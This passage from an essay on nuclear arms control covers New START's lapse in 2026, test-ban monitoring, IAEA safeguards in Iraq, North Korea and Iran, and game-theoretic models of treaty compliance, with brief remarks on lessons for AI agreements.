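In January 2023 the State Department thought that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two years later the State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes a passage expressing high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits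 on a large scale, but adding that it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

An excess of that size would have violated the treaty but posed little threat. A Pentagon report that Congress requested in its defence law for 2012 concluded that even a Russian surprise attack with a secretly enlarged force would have little or no effect on America's ability to retaliate. President Donald Trump later said that Russia was "grossly" violating New START. That is a fair description of Russia's refusal to allow inspections and share data, but no published American finding supports applying it to Russia's warhead numbers.

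### The last offer and the expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer required no new treaty and would not have restored inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Trump remained noncommittal, and Putin complained to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 4 February 2026 that he had received no answer. New START expired the next day, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

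A few hours later Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, reported that a White House spokesperson said she knew of no agreement between the two countries to observe the old limits in the meantime. The arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since a promise to avoid drastic steps is looser than a promise to keep the 1,550 ceiling. On the day the treaty expired, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021.

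The six months ended without a new agreement. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its spare nuclear capacity (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not discussing limits and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

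Gatilov's charge was self-serving, but the spare capacity he described exists on both sides. According to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, each country has roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. The deployed figure exceeds the treaty limit of 1,550 partly because the estimates count bomber weapons more fully than the treaty did. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* also warns of this potential for expansion. The United States could also try to reopen the four disabled tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. If it had enough missiles to fill those 56 tubes, it could deploy another 448 warheads at eight per missile.

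It is unclear whether either side has added warheads to its missiles since the treaty expired. A modest increase would be hard to see from space, and neither government has to tell the other how many warheads they carry.

### The demand that China join

The Trump administration's main objection to another agreement with Russia alone was that it would leave China free to expand its arsenal. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the day before New START expired that real arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, made the same case at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva whose members include China and Russia. He argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, and that extending New START would not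 have served American interests even if the law had allowed it. He also objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range weapons.

Concern about China had been growing before Trump returned to office. The Pentagon's nuclear review of October 2022 predicted that by the 2030s the United States would face two major nuclear powers at once. In 2023 Sullivan offered Russia and China separate talks without preconditions, but said that the limits the United States could accept with Russia would depend on China's build-up. Both countries reportedly declined.

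China regretted New START's end but said it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" because its forces were on a totally different scale from those of the United States and Russia. It has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023, according to SIPRI figures that Tandon cites. Experts quoted by Fox News expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. China may prefer to wait until it has nearly caught up, as the Soviet Union did before SALT.

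Even if China agreed to talk, a three-way ceiling would be hard to set. An equal limit of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while a limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to cut their deployed warheads by about 60 per cent. With unequal limits, if the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, China would have to have none. Russia also wants a new agreement to cover Britain and France, as Soviet negotiators did in the SALT talks. Medvedev, who signed New START as president, said there would never be a treaty on the American terms.

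The American argument is stronger for the 2030s than it was for 2026. China's whole stockpile was still less than half of what New START allowed the United States to deploy, so keeping the old limits for another year would probably have carried little military risk. But without inspections, the United States could not have been sure that Russia was complying.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was the first three-way meeting between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Trump had promoted it as a chance to pursue nuclear arms control, saying the three countries were in a unique position to reduce the number of nuclear weapons.

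The meeting lasted a little over an hour and produced a "peace declaration". Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reported that the Kremlin and Chinese state media had published the text but the White House had not yet released any document. In the main nuclear passages, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They did not propose limits on weapons or mention a three-way treaty. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted that the declaration also left open when, where and at what level the dialogue would take place.

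Xi called for all countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons completely, which committed China to nothing in the near term. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that working-level officials from the three countries would stay in contact. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

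That sentence dates from Reagan and Gorbachev's Geneva summit in November 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to create the conditions for the INF Treaty and START I. But American and Soviet negotiators had already resumed talks on limiting missiles by then, while the leaders in Shenzhen announced no such talks.

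## The test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among many states

Washington and Moscow could limit their own missiles without anyone else's consent, but they needed other countries to agree to stop nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, because any industrial country could in time build and test a bomb. These treaties needed as many members as possible, including states that had no satellites to watch the others. The members came to rely on international bodies for evidence, though not for enforcement.

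### The 1963 ban and the tests it left free

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and made the crew ill. Public pressure for a test ban grew, and in 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating one and stopped testing while they talked. Schelling cited this informal restraint in 1960 as an example of reciprocity. It ended much as his theory predicted, with the Soviet Union resuming testing in September 1961 and the United States following two weeks later.

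The negotiators' main technical problem was underground tests. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but a buried one may produce only a tremor, and the Soviet Union had many earthquakes about as strong as a small nuclear test. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides and sends out strong compression waves, while an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other, produces relatively more shear waves. Around 1960, however, seismometers were too few and too noisy to show this difference reliably for weak tremors.

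American negotiators therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors to look for signs of a test and drill for radioactive debris. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later came down to seven. The Soviet Union usually refused to admit inspectors, but in December 1962 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year. He believed American officials had hinted that three would be enough, and he would not go higher.

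The gap between three and seven inspections a year was smaller than it looked, because neither number would have made catching a secret test close to certain. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors picked tremors at random, seven visits would have about a 31 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about 14 per cent. The real odds were better, since inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors. President Kennedy needed a figure he could defend in the Senate, and Khrushchev thought every visit was a chance to spy.

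In July 1963 the three governments stopped trying to ban underground tests and finished a treaty banning all others in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without requiring any country to admit inspectors. It allows underground tests provided that no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

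In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding this limit. Many seismologists thought the Americans were overestimating the size of the Soviet tests. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the Nevada rock that American analysts used for comparison, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle the argument.

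### A sensor network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna preparing to carry it out, 187 states have signed the treaty and 178 have ratified it. But it cannot take effect until all 44 of the states it names have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.

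The signatories began building the International Monitoring System, the treaty's network of sensors, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The plan includes 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of these 337 facilities, 307 are now running.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
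| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the seismic part works. Many stations are arrays of instruments spread over several kilometres. Aligning and adding the recordings from 16 instruments strengthens the signal relative to random noise, so the array can in theory detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single instrument could detect. Software marks each moment when the ground shakes noticeably more than it did just before. It then searches for a seismic event whose place and time would explain the marks at several stations, and analysts review the result.

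Seismic waves can suggest an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear. To establish that, the network monitors radioactive gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test and drift for weeks. Every signatory can access the data, so a small country does not have to take an American or Russian accusation on trust. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

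The network can currently identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Whether it can identify smaller ones depends on where they occur. Kitov finds that the network's catalogue for one region of western China and its surroundings is complete only above about magnitude 4, but comparing new signals with recordings of earlier nearby events could lower the detection threshold about tenfold. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two American experts who thought this method might reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites.

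A cheat can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. According to Liang's summary of a 2012 US National Academies report, the best recorded reduction is a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in hard rock is a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 1,000 tonnes in rock might therefore look like one of 25 to 50 tonnes. Kitov estimates that this would require a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, and warns that gas could still escape through cracks and reveal the test. The cheat would also have to guess in advance how well the cavity would work.

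In doubtful cases, the treaty allows on-site inspections of areas up to 1,000 square kilometres if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. These inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force.

### The American accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing in this range. In his Geneva speech rejecting an extension of New START, DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Another American official later said the 2020 event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75.

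China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Trump had said the previous October that the United States, which has observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992, would test "on an equal basis" with others. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* quotes the Chinese ambassador in Geneva as saying that China was keeping its commitment to suspend tests.

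The CTBTO first stated that its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February it added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans named. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not establish their cause. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, points out that the events' coordinates lie well over 100 km from China's test site at Lop Nur. They are also nearly 60 km from each other, although locations for such weak events are uncertain.

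Other evidence was also inconclusive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found strong compression waves in the signal, which fit an explosion, but said that an earthquake recorded at a single good station could look the same. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS, an American research centre, found in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that satellite images did not settle the matter either. The US State Department had already accused China in 2020 of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors on its territory, according to PISM (2026), a Polish institute.

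If China did hold a secret test, the benefit to China would depend on the test's size. The National Academies thought that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield bombs, while 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help improve warhead designs. None of this would quickly change the nuclear balance. The greater danger may be political, since a charge that nobody can prove or disprove gives other governments a reason to test. An on-site inspection might have helped, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

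### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material.

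In return, the five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. The article sets no deadline, and inspectors can't check whether a country is negotiating in good faith as reliably as they can measure its uranium.

The right to peaceful technology makes the ban harder to check. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so the treaty lets a country come close to a bomb legally as long as it declares what it is doing.

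### How IAEA safeguards work

The Agency, founded in 1957, checks declarations in a sequence that its safeguards glossary sets out in detail.

1. **Declaration.** The state reports all its nuclear material from the stage at which the material is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. It also submits the design of each nuclear plant. Under the current rule it must do this as soon as it decides to build. An older rule asked for the design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors check that the building matches the drawings.
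2. **Material accounting.** The operator keeps books like those of a bank. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 520 kg, it should have 80 kg left. If a physical count finds 76 kg, the other 4 kg count as "material unaccounted for".
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors cannot watch every container all year. They put seals on some, which nobody can easily open and close again without leaving a trace, and install cameras that record movements between visits.
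4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with the state's reports, check the seals, count items, and weigh and sample some of the material. The IAEA warns them to look for dummy fuel assemblies, false records of waste and material that the operator has borrowed from another plant for the visit.
5. **Referral.** If something is wrong, the director general reports it to the Agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

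### How much they must detect, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The amounts and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the agency's glossary. The detection goals come from an earlier edition and apply where the agency has not confirmed that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity.

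| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if metal; 1–3 weeks if a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days if metal; 1–3 weeks if a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
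| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they exclude transporting the material and assembling the bomb. Even so, a monthly check on plutonium metal could come too late, because a state that removed 8 kg the day after a visit might finish the parts before the next one. The amounts are not especially cautious either, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and some physicists argue that a skilled designer could use much less.

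Large plants are the hardest to check by accounting. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and can measure it to within 1 per cent. Its books could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing had been stolen. Accounting alone could not tell a theft of 8 kg from ordinary error, though cameras, seals and inspectors who stay on site can reduce the risk. In a small country with one research reactor, by contrast, inspectors can count the fuel rods.

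### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT in good standing throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, checked the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in buildings the inspectors did not enter, including some at Tuwaitha.

The IAEA discovered the size of Iraq's programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June, an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Because inspections were months apart, that effort might have got well ahead before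 anyone noticed if the war hadn't stopped it.

The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been correct but incomplete. The Agency already had a legal duty to check for undeclared material, since a safeguards agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, but it had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 it started a reform programme that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can choose to sign.

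Under the protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. If a state has a protocol in force and the Agency finds no sign of hidden work, the Agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. Without a protocol, it can draw that conclusion only about the material a state has declared.

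### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and measured their americium, which builds up as plutonium decays and so shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea might have had far more plutonium than it admitted.

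In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of two North Korean sites where American satellite photographs suggested hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

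The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day, claiming it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The IAEA board again referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

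The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but the country could still leave the treaty and make weapons with nuclear facilities it had built as a member. Some governments have proposed that a state that withdraws should have to give back what it acquired under the treaty, but the members have never agreed on such a rule.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the strikes

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a large enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. In 2006 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused.

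The deal Iran signed with six powers and the European Union in 2015 was much stricter than ordinary safeguards. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge workshops. The deal also prevented members of the UN Security Council from using a veto to stop sanctions from returning. If a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and a single veto could block that vote.

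Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the Agency's access to the centrifuge workshops, and that April it began enriching to 60 per cent. Uranium at 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach 90. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988 of the other atoms, and reaching 90 per cent means removing only about four more.

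On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The Agency had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent, the total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

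The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume. Later that month, UN sanctions returned under the mechanism in the 2015 deal, despite objections from Russia and China. In November the IAEA board demanded that Iran account for the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

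Inspectors had some access to undamaged sites but none to the bombed ones. In February 2026 the Agency saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly driving to the entrance of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran answered that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped altogether until June, when inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant.

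Inspectors can now visit only Bushehr. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including a new enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the Agency does not know. The Agency also cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has left. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the Agency believes more than 200 kg of the most enriched material remains at one site, which would be nearly five significant quantities.

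The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any action. Iran's president has said his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, but talks with the United States have stalled.

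In November the Agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then the Agency had gone about 17 months without full information on uranium that it aims to check every month. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a debate on leaving the NPT. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported the foreign ministry's reply that it had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty.

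The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which inspectors could not have done. They also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge about the uranium. Iran is responsible for refusing access, and it had restricted inspectors long before the strikes. But a state whose declared sites have been attacked has a new reason not to declare where its material is.

### An agency without enforcement power

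The IAEA, which some writers want to copy for AI, can inspect only where a state's agreements allow. It can ask for a special inspection, as it did in North Korea, but it cannot force a state to accept one. It has no spies or satellites and depends partly on commercial images and on intelligence from its members, who have their own interests. Its strongest sanction is a report to the Security Council, where a permanent member can block action against an ally, as Baruch feared in 1946. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the latest referral of Iran "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

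The Agency can still produce evidence that does not come from a rival government. Early in 2003 it reported finding no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States claimed otherwise and invaded, but the Agency was right. Sound evidence did not stop a powerful accuser, just as it had not stopped North Korea.

Inspections probably deter cheating most among governments that depend on trade, foreign reactor fuel or an ally's protection, because they could lose these if the board finds against them. North Korea had little trade to lose, and China, its neighbour, did not want it to collapse. According to the glossary, the Agency can offer "credible assurances" but not absolute assurance.

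### The complaint that the treaty is unequal

India refused to join the NPT because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, which Indian officials have called nuclear apartheid. Inspection is unequal too. A non-nuclear member must put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, while each of the five offers a list of facilities from which the International Atomic Energy Agency picks a few. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the Agency's conclusion for the five that year, which was that material at the selected sites had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it from safeguards, as the agreements permit.

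States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have sometimes fared better than its members. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against selling reactors and fuel to countries without full safeguards, although India had tested nuclear weapons. In 2025 Israel, which never joined the treaty and almost certainly has nuclear weapons, bombed safeguarded facilities in Iran, which is a member. Defenders of the strikes answer that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had just found.

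The complaint is strongest on disarmament. American and Russian stockpiles are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than 50 years after promising to negotiate disarmament. China is expanding its arsenal, and no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since February 2026. In 2017, frustrated non-nuclear states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its roughly 75 parties, none of which has any.

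The unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not so far driven many states out. North Korea is the only one to have announced its withdrawal, and in 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. A non-nuclear member gives up the bomb but gets some assurance that its neighbours have done the same, and that benefit does not depend on whether the United States or Russia disarms.

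## Why rivals complied without an enforcer, and when they did not

No authority punished the Soviet Union for the Krasnoyarsk radar or Russia for the 9M729 missile, and sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Even so, Washington and Moscow stayed within the main numerical limits of nearly every treaty between them for as long as it lasted. Schelling expected reciprocity to make such compliance possible, and a short calculation shows when it can.

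### Reciprocity and the speed of detection

Game theorists describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals each choose whether to arm or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one country's payoffs on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Country arms | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S (Axelrod 2000). Theorists usually add that R must exceed the average of S and T, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns cheating. The scores here (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) meet both conditions. If the rivals play only once, each scores higher by arming, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore arm and get 1, although both could have had 3 if neither had armed.

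Repeating the game gives each side something to lose. The discount factor, *d*, is the value a government puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A government that expects to lose power soon has a low *d*. Suppose a country cheats in secret, its rival discovers this after *k* rounds, and both then arm forever.

1. Permanent restraint is worth R + R*d* + R*d*² + …, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*).
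2. Cheating brings T for *k* rounds, worth T(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*), and then P in every later round, worth P*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*).
3. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − *d*ᵏ) + P*d*ᵏ.
4. Rearranging gives *d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Rounds before the rival responds (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

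For a government with a *d* of 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15. Cheating is worth 9 if the rival responds after one round, but about 18.4 if the rival takes five, so the government would break the treaty only if it expected the slower response. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) likewise stresses that states must be able to tell cooperation from cheating.

Slow detection does less harm when cheating brings little gain. If T were 3.5, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and a government with a *d* of about 0.72 would keep the treaty even if its rival took five rounds to respond. The superpowers were in roughly this position, because a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered beside thousands of warheads. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) similarly argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a country allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less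 monitoring than one allowed none.

### False alarms, weak responses and decisive cheating

The calculation assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If there were a 5 per cent chance of one each year, and any accusation ended the treaty for good, two honest countries would have about a 60 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years (0.95¹⁰). Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, since a country might be punished even if it complied. In practice, the superpowers complained before they retaliated. The United States, for example, kept to SALT I during the years it took to identify the Soviet control bunkers.

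Patience can also protect a state that is cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This fits the 9M729 case, in which the United States withdrew from the treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia. But Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and Biden's administration began withholding data within weeks of Putin's suspension of New START.

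A more serious problem arises if the cheat can win before the response comes. The formula assumes that the game continues and that the cheat gets only 1 in every later round. A country whose secret programme let it disarm its rival would never face those rounds. Neither superpower could expect to disarm the other, because the other's missile submarines would have survived to retaliate. The danger may be greater with AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, finds that detection can come too late to remove the gain from cheating.

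### Inspection as a security risk

Rivals who want a treaty often refuse the inspections needed to detect cheating quickly. Coe and Vaynman argue that they refuse because access that reassures one side may also show it how to attack the other. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another might respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. Inspectors must have a good enough chance of catching the first state to deter it from cheating, but they must not learn so much about its forces that the other state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 70 per cent chance of detection. If the first state can safely allow inspections that give an 80 per cent chance, the two states can settle on anything from 70 to 80. If it can safely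 allow only 50, no level of inspection suits both, and they fail to agree even though each would prefer a treaty to an arms race.

The model implies that if inspection carried no such risk, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country that started to arm under a treaty would gain no more than it would without one, because its rival would see the move at once and respond at its usual speed. This seems too optimistic for a long treaty, because a country that had closed its missile factories to comply might respond more slowly than one that had kept them open.

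Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

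Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who examined it could have learned how to get past his protection. American officials mistook his caution for proof that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have opened up fully and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because the United States disregarded the IAEA's findings when it invaded and might have dismissed a fuller inspection as well.

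The Cold War evidence for Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets is mixed. Satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors, as the trade-off would predict. In the INF talks, American officials retreated from their own proposal for inspections anywhere once they considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk eased the trade-off because it revealed little about permitted missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders decided that the military was resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. But Gorbachev offered thorough inspections before Washington had narrowed its demands, and he badly wanted a treaty for other reasons, so the trade-off explains his concession less well than it explains the American retreat.

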